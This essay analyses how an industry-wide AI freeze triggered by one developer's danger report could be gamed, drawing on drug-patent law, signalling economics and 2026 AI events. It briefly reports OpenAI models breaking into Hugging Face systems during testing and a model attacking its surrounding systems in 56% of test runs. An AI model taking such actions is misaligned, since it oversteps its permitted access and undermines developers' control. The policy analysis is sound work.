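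This clean record is only weakly reassuring, because no developer has yet had an automatic trigger to exploit. Proof can also take years to emerge. In the Suboxone case, eight years passed between Reckitt's petition and the guilty plea over its false data, and the lawyers in the new antitrust case have only just started work.

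## Deciding whose finding counts and who confirms it

An industry-wide freeze can take effect as soon as one developer files a threshold report, or only after someone else has confirmed the finding. An immediate freeze saves days that may matter if the danger is real, but it also lets that developer choose when its rivals stop work.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that its new model Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company still planned to release Astra widely, but would at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities. The announcement did not restrict other developers, but a law that froze every comparable model on the basis of one developer's unconfirmed report could have stopped Anthropic's work the same day, while both companies were preparing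 to go public.

### Automatic stays in American drug law

Since 1984, American law has let brand-name drug companies automatically delay a generic competitor by suing it. Under the Hatch-Waxman Amendments, a company that wants to sell a generic medicine before the original's patents expire can declare that those patents are invalid or do not cover its product. The brand-name company then has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA may not approve the generic for 30 months, unless the patents expire or a court rules for the generic company sooner. No judge has to look at the merits of the lawsuit before this "30-month stay" begins.

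The FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration*, a 2002 study based on documents subpoenaed from brand-name and generic companies, covers 104 drugs whose patents a generic company challenged between 1992 and 2000. The FTC told Congress that brand-name companies sued the first challenger over 72% of the drugs. The generic company won 73% of the cases that courts decided. Many cases were settled or still pending, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of all the lawsuits were weak, but a weak lawsuit delayed a generic as much as a strong one.

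A single 30-month stay did little harm. The FDA took 25 months and 15 days on average to approve a generic whose maker had not been sued, so most of the 30 months passed while the agency was reviewing the product anyway. Multiple stays did more harm. A brand-name company could add a patent to the FDA's register after the generic company had applied. The generic company then had to respond to the new patent, and the brand-name company could sue again, starting another 30 months.

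The FTC counted eight drugs with extra stays, six of them since 1998. The extra delay ranged from 4 to 40 months. Courts had ruled on the added patents in four of the eight cases, and each time they found the patent invalid or not infringed. The FDA had not checked whether the patents belonged on the register, saying it lacked the expertise and staff. Generic companies couldn't sue to have them removed.

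Congress largely followed the FTC's advice in the Medicare Modernization Act of 2003. A generic application now faces only one stay, based on patents that the brand-name company submitted before the generic company applied. A generic company that is sued can also ask the court to correct or remove a wrongly listed patent. Congress kept the automatic stay, which suggests that lawmakers considered repeated stays more harmful than a single delay of predictable length.

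The study also found a weakness in relying on one competitor to bring a challenge. The first generic company to challenge a patent earned 180 days as the only generic on the market, and the FDA couldn't approve later applicants until that period ended. If the first challenger made a deal with the brand-name company and stayed off the market, later applicants had to wait too. Of 20 final settlements, 14 had the potential to cause this delay. In an AI freeze, any developer whose work has stopped should therefore be able to contest the report, since the leader might offer a single challenger a licence or supply contract to drop its objection.

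### Petitions that ask a regulator for delay

A company can also ask the FDA directly to hold back a competitor, as Reckitt did with Suboxone. In 2007 Congress barred the agency from delaying a generic because of such a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA must answer within 150 days, down from 180 before 2012. It may reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue.

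Petitioners must certify that they have included the unfavourable information they know about. They must also disclose who is paying them and the date they first learned the facts they rely on. The date is particularly useful for AI because it would expose a developer that held back a true finding until it could hurt a rival.

The law professor Michael Carrier and co-author Carl Minniti examined petitions of this kind from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA denied 92%. Some of the denied petitions were probably sincere, since a company can be honestly wrong about the science or ask for something the agency already intends to do. Still, if every petition had automatically frozen the generic, the freeze would have been wrong about nine times in ten, in the FDA's judgement, and companies would probably have filed more petitions.

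A deadline limits the damage without removing it. The FDA took all of its 150 days to refuse Reckitt's petition.

### Why checkable evidence is worth more than a warning

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an official can learn from an expert who wants to influence the decision. The expert knows the facts and can say anything without penalty. The official knows roughly how far the expert's wishes differ from the public's.

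To apply this to a threshold report, suppose the danger from a model is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger. Alder, the hypothetical leader, wants them stricter by an amount *b*, because the restrictions also hold back Birch. If the official believed Alder's exact figures, Alder would add *b* to each one. The official would learn to subtract it, and Alder would add more, so the official can't believe any exact figure.

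If *b* is small, the official can still believe a vague statement from Alder. With *b* = 0.1, Alder can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The official responds to "low" with restrictions of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range. If the danger is exactly 0.3, Alder would like restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. The more Alder profits from a freeze, the less the official can learn from its warnings, even true ones, and once *b* reaches 0.25 the official can learn nothing even from "high" or "low".

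An official can learn much more from evidence that can be checked. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper in 1981 that considered a seller who can hide evidence but can't forge it. Suppose developers that want a freeze can prove how many of 20 practice networks their model broke into. A developer with 20 break-ins shows its result. The official now assumes that a silent developer has 19 at most, so a developer with 19 also shows its result to avoid being assumed to have fewer. The same reasoning applies to 18, then 17, and so on until almost every developer has shown its result.

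If a report leaves out test logs, an official should treat that as a sign that the logs would weaken it. This inference holds only if the official knows the logs exist, which is a reason to require developers to register important tests before running them. It also fails if a developer has a good reason for secrecy, such as not wanting to publish instructions for an attack. Showing the evidence to a tester in confidence solves most of that problem.

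Having a tester check reports can make them much better evidence of danger. Suppose a leader has 100 opportunities to file a report, and the danger is real in 20 of them. If every report automatically freezes the leader's rivals, the leader may file all 100, and an official who sees a report should still put the chance of real danger at 20%. Now add a tester who confirms 90% of the real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. The tester would confirm 18 reports correctly and 8 wrongly, so a confirmed report would be right 69% of the time. Requiring confirmation may also discourage the leader from filing weak reports.

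### What a tester can confirm in an AI model

Testers can most easily confirm that a task was done when they can try the result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

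The HAWK attack is simple to verify, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed, which nobody can confirm just by running a program. A computer-checked proof may help, but an expert still has to verify that the theorem matches what the researchers mean to claim.

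A working attack also doesn't show what the model contributed. Alder's engineers could have written the code themselves or guided the model past every difficult step. To confirm a capability, testers need the model itself, the same tools and a fresh task that the developer didn't choose. They should record how many attempts and hints the model needed. For biological and chemical weapons, no responsible tester will carry out the full task, so confirmation has to rest on harmless substitutes and expert judgement and will be weaker.

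The testers then have to establish how much the model adds to what people can already do. If Alder's model breaks into 12 of 20 practice networks and a freely downloadable model breaks into 11, a freeze on Birch would protect almost nobody, even if Alder's report is accurate. The dispute over Fable 5 in June was about this comparison, which the government seems to have made only after acting. A trigger should require the comparison before a full freeze, and the testers, not the reporter, should choose which existing models and tools to include.

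### Thresholds that nobody can refute

Some thresholds apply even if no one has found a danger. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model definitely needed these safeguards. It had clearly ruled out the risk for earlier models, but could not do so for Opus 4 because the model's knowledge of such weapons had improved. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone.

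This was a sensible rule for a company to apply to itself. Waiting for certainty could have meant releasing a dangerous model, while too much caution cost Anthropic some money and meant that users had some questions refused. As a trigger for freezing competitors, the same wording would give the leading developer an easy advantage. "We cannot rule it out" describes the developer's own uncertainty, which careless testing increases. An outside tester who fails to find the danger hasn't refuted the claim, because a better test might still find it.

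Statistics can make such a threshold partly refutable. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% standard. After 300 straight failures, the limit falls to about 1%. A trigger could therefore define "ruled out" as, for example, a success rate below 1% on a named set of tasks with named tools. The tasks might still be the wrong ones, and new tools might make the model more capable next month, but the official would at least know what result was needed to rule the capability out.

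A legislature can also use two standards. If a developer reports that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability in its own model, that could be enough to require safeguards on that model, while a freeze on anyone else would require a positive finding that a tester has reproduced.

### Who could check a report in December 2026

CAISI, the American government centre whose researchers tested Fable's safeguards in June, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

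CAISSI, the US AI testing agency, is poorly equipped to judge an urgent report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently become informally involved in supervising the staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Some people hope closeness to the president will bring the agency more money, while others fear inconvenient findings will be softened or buried.

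The standards are also hard for outsiders to see. The White House's June order directed several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner adds that it was unclear whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could prevent an allied country's testers from giving a second opinion.

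Keeping test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret. If the threshold is secret, a developer can't tell whether it has to report, and a rival can't tell whether the government applied the same threshold to everyone.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed with the White House on 29 September. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company will hire its own auditor, and they haven't agreed on a deadline for finishing the audits. Anthropic's embedded evaluators already have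 closer access than this arrangement provides.

Nearly all of this access depends on the developer's consent, at least until Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. A company that reports a danger and wants a freeze will usually consent gladly. Its rivals may refuse, although a tester would need to examine their models to learn whether they pose the same danger. In Europe, the AI Office can demand access even if the company objects.

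### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two competitors provided the best recent example of a confirmed finding. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone built the models. The companies are not publishing their methods, and the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms.

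*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing order in which the public heard of the discovery. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, but outside cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged a faster move to those newer standards because AI companies had privately disclosed different weaknesses. The same day it joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared while investors tried to work out what had happened.

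Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then supported the American account. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. He saw no immediate threat, and the centre kept its timetable for replacing old encryption, which sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems.

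Two companies that compete for the same customers reported similar discoveries, and the government agency that knows most about codes took them seriously enough to tell operators of the most sensitive networks to hurry. This is much stronger evidence than one developer's warning. The companies also asked for nothing that would stop a rival. They supported an upgrade that they have to make too, and moved their own deadline up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

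Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. The British centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how anyone had checked it, so the two agencies may have relied on the same analysis. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so the public, unlike officials who have the dates, can't judge how promptly the companies reported or how independent the two discoveries were.

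A cryptographic weakness is also unusually easy to confirm, because mathematicians can check it without using the model. It remains a weakness even if a person did most of the work. A threshold report makes a claim about the model, for instance that an untrained user could find such weaknesses with it. Neither government has publicly confirmed anything like that. Freezing similar models based on the NSA's notice would have meant treating a finding about cryptography as proof of an AI capability.

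Under any trigger, a report can move markets before testers start checking it, and officials make this worse when they describe the same danger in different tones. One agency should speak for the government during a check, and people who know about an unpublished report should not trade on it.

### Choosing the confirmer

A government tester has no product to sell and can see classified information. It can examine several companies' models without passing one company's secrets to another. The main risk is political pressure. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. The think tank is critical of Trump, but the risk exists under any president. A statute can reduce this risk by giving the tester a secure budget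 and requiring it to publish its conclusion, with dangerous details removed. The statute should also forbid a full freeze until the tester has reported. The government apparently didn't wait for such a report in June.

Several testers are harder to pressure than one and can correct each other's mistakes. The table extends the earlier example, in which 20 of 100 reports describe a real danger and each tester judges correctly 90% of the time.

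| Confirmation needed | Real dangers confirmed, out of 20 | Unfounded reports confirmed, out of 80 | Chance that a confirmed report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One tester | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Both of two testers | 16.2 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Two of three testers | 19.4 | 2.2 | 90% |

Requiring two testers to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but misses nearly 4 of the 20 real dangers. Accepting the majority view of three testers produces few false alarms and misses few real dangers. These figures assume that the testers make their mistakes independently. If all three run the reporter's test with the reporter's tools, they will repeat the same error, and three confirmations will be little better evidence than one. Each tester should therefore design at least part of its test, and the official, not the reporter, should choose the testers.

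A second AI lab has the most skill to confirm a finding, and may have a similar model to experiment on. In a modest precedent, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in summer 2025 and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic even found that one OpenAI model, o3, was better aligned with safety goals than its own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. These results are encouraging, but no freeze depended on them.

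The official should ask what the second lab would lose by confirming the report. If Birch is about to catch up with Alder but says, after testing, that Alder's report is right and both should stop, it deserves to be believed because it is speaking against its own interest. If Birch says the report is wrong, it may only be protecting its launch. Agreement also means little when both labs would profit, for example if two leading companies confirm a danger whose remedy mainly stops smaller ones. In the Hydrolevel case, a competitor did great damage by answering a safety question under someone else's name, so a lab that confirms a finding should do so openly.

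The most workable system seems to be one in which a government tester makes the official finding and selects two outside evaluators, who also vote on the result. Rival labs could submit evidence but not vote. If the evaluators outvote the government tester, it should have to explain publicly why it disagrees. CAISSI couldn't run this system on its present budget.

### How long a provisional hold should last

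Confirming a report takes time, and a real danger may spread in the meantime. A provisional hold is a short freeze that covers this period and lapses unless testers confirm the report. It needs a time limit because the leader profits from the hold even if testers don't confirm its report. In the original worked example, a six-month freeze on training that left current models on sale was worth $700 million to Alder. At the same rate, a 30-day hold is worth about $117 million and a 10-day hold about $39 million, before any fine.

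The danger of waiting depends mostly on who can already use the model. If Alder has found a hacking ability in an unreleased model, criminals can't use it unless someone steals the model or it escapes, so there is usually time for testing. If millions of people can already use the ability, a few hours may matter, and the urgent step is to restrict the released model. Stopping a rival's unfinished training run doesn't prevent attacks that use the released model.

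An official can compare the two costs directly. A hold is worth keeping when

p × h > c

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *h* is the daily harm the hold would prevent if it is, and *c* is the daily cost of the hold to developers and their customers. Suppose that *h* is $400 million and *c* is $40 million. The hold is then justified while *p* is above 10%. It starts at 20%, so a hold makes sense. If the first tester fails to confirm the danger, *p* drops to about 3% and the hold should end. If the tester confirms it, *p* rises to 69% and the hold should continue.

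If the danger were much graver, with *h* at $4 billion, a hold would be justified down to a 1% chance, so one failed test would not be enough to end it. The hold should end after a second independent failure, which would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. Nobody will know these numbers precisely in the first week, but writing them down forces the reporter and its critics to say which one they dispute.

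The time needed for testing also sets a minimum length for the hold. Checking a piece of attack code may take hours, and repeated trials on practice networks perhaps a week or two, while an uplift study can take much longer. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the voluntary American review of new models allows up to 30 days. A reasonable starting point would be a 14-day hold, with one extension to 30 days if at least one tester has reproduced the central result by day 14. If a full uplift study is still under way on day 30, the official should have to decide on the available evidence instead of extending the hold again.

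The 30-month stay in drug law did little harm when it ran alongside a review that the generic drug needed anyway. The same could be true of a hold on a model already undergoing government tests before release. A hold on training does more harm because no such review is taking place.

AI developers could also stack holds, as drug companies have stacked stays. Alder could report a hacking ability in May, a chemistry result in June and a biology result in July, and keep Birch on hold all summer without having a single report confirmed. The rule should therefore allow only one hold for everything the reporter knew on the day it filed. A later report could start another hold only if it rests on test results that didn't exist when the first report was filed, which the dated logs would show.

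## Deciding who is frozen, from what and for how long

Once testers have confirmed a threshold report, the trigger must specify who has to stop work, which work they have to stop, and for how long. The leader's gain depends mostly on these terms. In the worked example, Alder gained $700 million from a six-month ban on training if it could keep selling its current model, and lost $500 million if it could not.

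### Every developer, or only those whose models fail

A freeze can cover every developer above a certain size, or only those whose own models show the same dangerous capability in the same test. The narrower version usually gives the leader less of an advantage, but how much less depends on how advanced its competitors' models are.

Suppose the threshold is exactly at the level of Alder's current model. Birch hasn't reached it, so Birch keeps training and catches up in month 6 as planned. Alder ends up $500 million worse off than if it had kept quiet. If the threshold is lower and Birch crosses it after 3 months, Birch has to stop there until the freeze ends and catches up in month 9, so Alder gains $100 million. If Birch has already crossed it, Alder gains the full $700 million.

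Under this rule, a leader would do best to withhold its result until its followers' models had crossed the threshold too. The delay would be visible in the dates of its test logs. Followers would instead be tempted to avoid finding the capability in their own models. If a follower did this, its model would probably improve steadily on general tests but stay just under the threshold on the dangerous tasks. The official testers should therefore run the test themselves and repeat it while training continues.

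A blanket freeze is safer if the test is unreliable or if a model might cross the threshold in the middle of a training run. But it also lets a leading developer halt everyone by reporting a finding about its own model. If that has happened, testing will show that most of the frozen models lack the capability. A reasonable compromise is to allow a blanket freeze only during the provisional hold, then restrict only developers whose models show the capability.

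In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wants federal safety rules to cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems, and not to entrench the companies already in front. Exempting start-ups protects them from a freeze aimed at someone else, but a small developer with an efficient training method could then reach the capability threshold without anyone checking. The exemption should therefore depend on what a model can do as well as on its developer's budget.

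If developers agree privately to the freeze, its scope also affects whether it is legal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and that a coordinated pause might count as one. Sharing an auditor makes the arrangement easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products. If a statute required the pause, obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

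### Training, internal use, release and sale

Which activity officials should stop depends on the danger. If the danger comes from a model already on sale, they need to restrict that model. But if a model might attack other systems by itself, the danger begins before release. A ban on sales would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability during development as well.

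A ban on releases helps a leader most when its follower is close behind. If Birch is six months behind, it finishes training just as a six-month ban ends and loses no time. If it is one month behind, it has to wait five months with a finished model, which is worth 10 to Alder, minus whatever Alder loses by delaying its own next product.

Internal use of unreleased models is easy to overlook. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, which outsiders could not yet use, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A leader that can keep using such a model during a training freeze can design its next one faster than followers who have nothing comparable. If this cut Alder's lost progress from 5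 to 2, its gain from the freeze would rise from 7 to 10.

Banning all internal use would also stop the people trying to make the model safe. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower restriction that OpenAI imposed after the Hugging Face break-in. The company stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and moved safety research into more secure systems first. A statute could follow the same order, with an outside tester approving each exception.

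The most valuable exemption from a freeze is the one for models already on sale. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) remarks that it is convenient for a company if its competitors pause while its own revenue continues. The exemption is reasonable for models that lack the reported capability, or whose safeguards an outside tester has found adequate. Otherwise it leaves the public exposed to the model that prompted the report.

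Exempting models already on the market also gives a developer a reason to rush a model out just before reporting. Product-safety officials call this problem stockpiling, in which manufacturers build up supplies of an old product before a new rule takes effect. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission included a provision against it in its proposed *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). An AI trigger could exclude from the exemption any model that the reporter released after first seeing the dangerous result.

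| Activity stopped | Failure it invites | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers relabel training as testing or maintenance | Use of computing power barely falls |
| Release of new models | Developers stockpile finished models | Several launches on the day the ban ends |
| Internal use | Staff use the model for "safety" work that also speeds up the next model | Usage logs and changes to the company's code |
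| Sale of the reported model | The developer keeps selling a near-copy under another name | The copy shows the same capability in the same test |

### Restricting the reporter first

A reporter-first rule restricts the reporting developer's own model before, or more heavily than, its rivals' models. It is meant to make developers lose enough by reporting that nobody files a report for profit.

A short hold on Alder's best model before a general training freeze would not cancel Alder's gain from the freeze. Each month without the model on sale costs Alder $200 million, so a 14-day provisional hold would cost it about $93 million. If a six-month training freeze on everyone followed, with the model back on sale, Alder would gain $700 million from the freeze and come out about $600 million ahead. That gain would disappear only if the model stayed off sale for 3½ of the six months.

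The main objection to the rule is that a developer that finds and reports a real danger could lose its best product for months, while one that never looked would keep selling. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Nick Moës of The Future Society, who argued that OpenAI would risk being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down and its rivals didn't. He wants any pause to cover the whole industry.

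The objection is right about the incentive. The rule costs Alder the same whether the danger is real or invented, so it cannot separate honest reports from dishonest ones, but it can bring the profit from either kind close to zero. An official should therefore aim for a restriction that roughly cancels what the reporter would gain from the freeze, and leave punishment to penalties that apply only to overstated reports. The estimates of Alder's income are too rough for anyone to bring the profit to exactly zero.

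OpenAI came close to voluntarily following a reporter-first rule in August 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, its unreleased model. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic did not join in, saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

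OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It therefore doesn't seem to have lost its place near the front by stopping first, although it described "great cost and delays" to its research and published no figure. One case can't settle the matter, and the training pause followed a break-in that OpenAI could hardly have hidden for long. The warning about Astra is better evidence of candour, since outsiders had not seen the test results. But Astra was not yet on sale, so OpenAI had no existing income from it to lose.

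If a reporter-first rule is too harsh, developers will stop filing threshold reports, and outside researchers will keep finding dangerous capabilities that should have been reported. A rule that is too weak will mostly produce reports about models that developers were about to replace anyway. Applying the same restrictions when an outsider finds the capability would reduce the incentive to stay quiet, because silence would then protect a developer's sales only until someone else found it.

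A narrower restriction also means that a developer loses less by reporting a danger honestly. If a limit like the one on Astra's hacking abilities deals with the danger, the developer doesn't need to take the whole model off sale. But it then gives up less, so the freeze on its rivals should be correspondingly narrow.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A reporting company's own safety framework may show how long it would hold back without a law. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies judged their models' risks partly by comparison with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

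OpenAI's version has the clearest conditions. Before relaxing a safeguard, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. It describes some safeguards as effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

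Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the commitment is tied to competitors and covers models that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI research.

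- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match them.

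If a careless rival is close behind, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic perhaps the most striking example of companies giving in to competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change answered that the policy had always allowed for dropping key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

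These clauses matter to anyone judging a threshold report because they mean a leader's voluntary restraint may end just as a follower catches up, which is also when a freeze on the follower is most attractive. A leader with such a clause could sincerely argue that a freeze would preserve its lead and so let it keep its promise to wait. If Alder declares that Birch's model is equally dangerous and poorly protected, it can use that claim both to ask for a freeze on Birch and, under such a clause, to loosen its own safeguards.

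Such claims are easy to get wrong because, as Williams and colleagues point out, companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities and can't see all of a competitor's safeguards. If several companies rely on clauses like these, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. Standards could also decline through a series of small changes, each of which looks harmless compared with what is already on the market. An official could spot this by comparing successive versions of a company's framework with the dates of its rivals' releases.

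A trigger should therefore make a reporter's duties independent of what its rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes thresholds set against a fixed point in the past from those that count only the risk a model adds. Both are useful here. Comparing a model with tools available today shows whether a freeze would protect anyone. Safeguards should have to meet a fixed standard, because otherwise developers could use each release with weak safeguards to justify the next.

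### Letting followers catch up

A catch-up allowance lets followers keep working during a freeze until they reach the leader's existing level. In the worked example, Birch again catches up on schedule and Alder loses 5 by reporting. If the freeze lasts a year, Birch reaches Alder's level halfway through and has to wait there, which leaves Alder 10 worse off. The allowance removes the leader's advantage more directly than any other change to the freeze, because that advantage consists of keeping followers behind.

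Anthropic makes the main argument against this in its essay on self-improving AI, warning that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". It expects a pause by one company to change who is in front but achieve little else. Anthropic wants developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with ways to verify that the others have stopped.

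Anthropic was among the leaders when it wrote this, so the argument suited its interests, but a simple calculation supports the argument. Suppose Alder's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and Birch's would have a 3% chance at the same capability level because Birch is less careful. Letting Birch catch up raises the total risk from 1% to about 4%. If Birch first had to adopt safeguards as good as Alder's, the total would be about 2%, still double the risk from Alder alone. An allowance therefore increases the risk even if every follower behaves well.

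That downside is greatest if the danger is a model acting against its developer's wishes, since each new model is another chance for this to happen. If the danger is misuse, a second model may add little danger once criminals can use the first. Williams and colleagues caution that this holds only if criminals know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and wouldn't benefit from combining the two. They think criminals probably would benefit from combining them.

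An allowance is also harder to police than a complete ban. Training runs are already much easier to conceal than missile silos, according to Anthropic's essay. Inspectors enforcing a complete ban only have to find a large training run, whereas those enforcing an allowance must also judge whether a permitted run is about to exceed what is allowed, and a model can acquire a new ability between tests.

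A sensible allowance would let Birch improve its model's general abilities up to Alder's level, but only with the safeguards the danger requires. For example, Birch could leave dangerous biology out of its training data. It would have to declare its planned computing power and let testers examine the model at fixed points. If Birch abused the allowance, testers would see the model jump past Alder's level between two checks, or computing bills too large for the declared run. If the danger is loss of control and nobody has working safeguards, no allowance is safe, and officials would have to reduce the leader's gain in some other way.

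### When the freeze ends

A freeze with no end date is worth more to the leader every month. A fixed expiry date limits the gain without removing it.

A freeze could expire while the danger remains, because developers might simply wait it out without making their models safer. Officials therefore need a way to renew a freeze, but renewal should require new evidence. One workable rule would be a 90-day limit, with extensions of up to 60 days if testers have repeated the central test within the previous month and still found the danger. If a renewal request relies on the original test logs, the freeze is probably no longer justified.

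A developer should also be able to leave the freeze early by showing that its safeguards work. Anthropic writes in its essay that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". In its scaling policy, it asks for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. That standard is too vague for an exit condition. It would favour the company with the most safety staff, which is often the leader, because that company would write the most persuasive argument.

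Test results are a better basis for an exit rule, provided the leader doesn't choose the tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the kind of figures such a rule could use. In a set of attempts to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the tests and decided for itself that it could resume. A follower's model might be just as safe and still do badly on tests built around the weaknesses of OpenAI's models.

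The cost of a safeguard can also exclude followers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the usage it monitors. A rule requiring this system would burden a company short of chips more heavily. An exit condition should therefore set the result a safeguard must achieve and let developers choose the method.

Even a fair exit test favours whoever started work first. Suppose Alder begins building safeguards before it reports and so leaves the freeze after 2 months, while Birch leaves after 6. Alder loses less progress than under an equal freeze, and its gain rises from 7 to about 10. Making everyone wait for the slowest developer would prevent this, but one stubborn or incompetent company could then keep the whole industry frozen. If only the developer that made the report has passed after 2 or 3 months, officials should check whether the test depends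 on something only that developer has.

### If the leader holds the fix

Sometimes the leader does own the only practical solution. The American table-saw maker SawStop has been in this position for more than twenty years. Its saws detect a finger touching the blade and stop the blade within milliseconds.

The CPSC estimated that American emergency departments treated about 26,500 people for table-saw blade injuries in 2017, including about 2,800 with amputations. The industry's voluntary standard has required newer blade guards since 2010, but they produced no visible fall in injuries. *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* cited a staff estimate that technology like SawStop's could prevent or reduce 70–90% of blade injuries.

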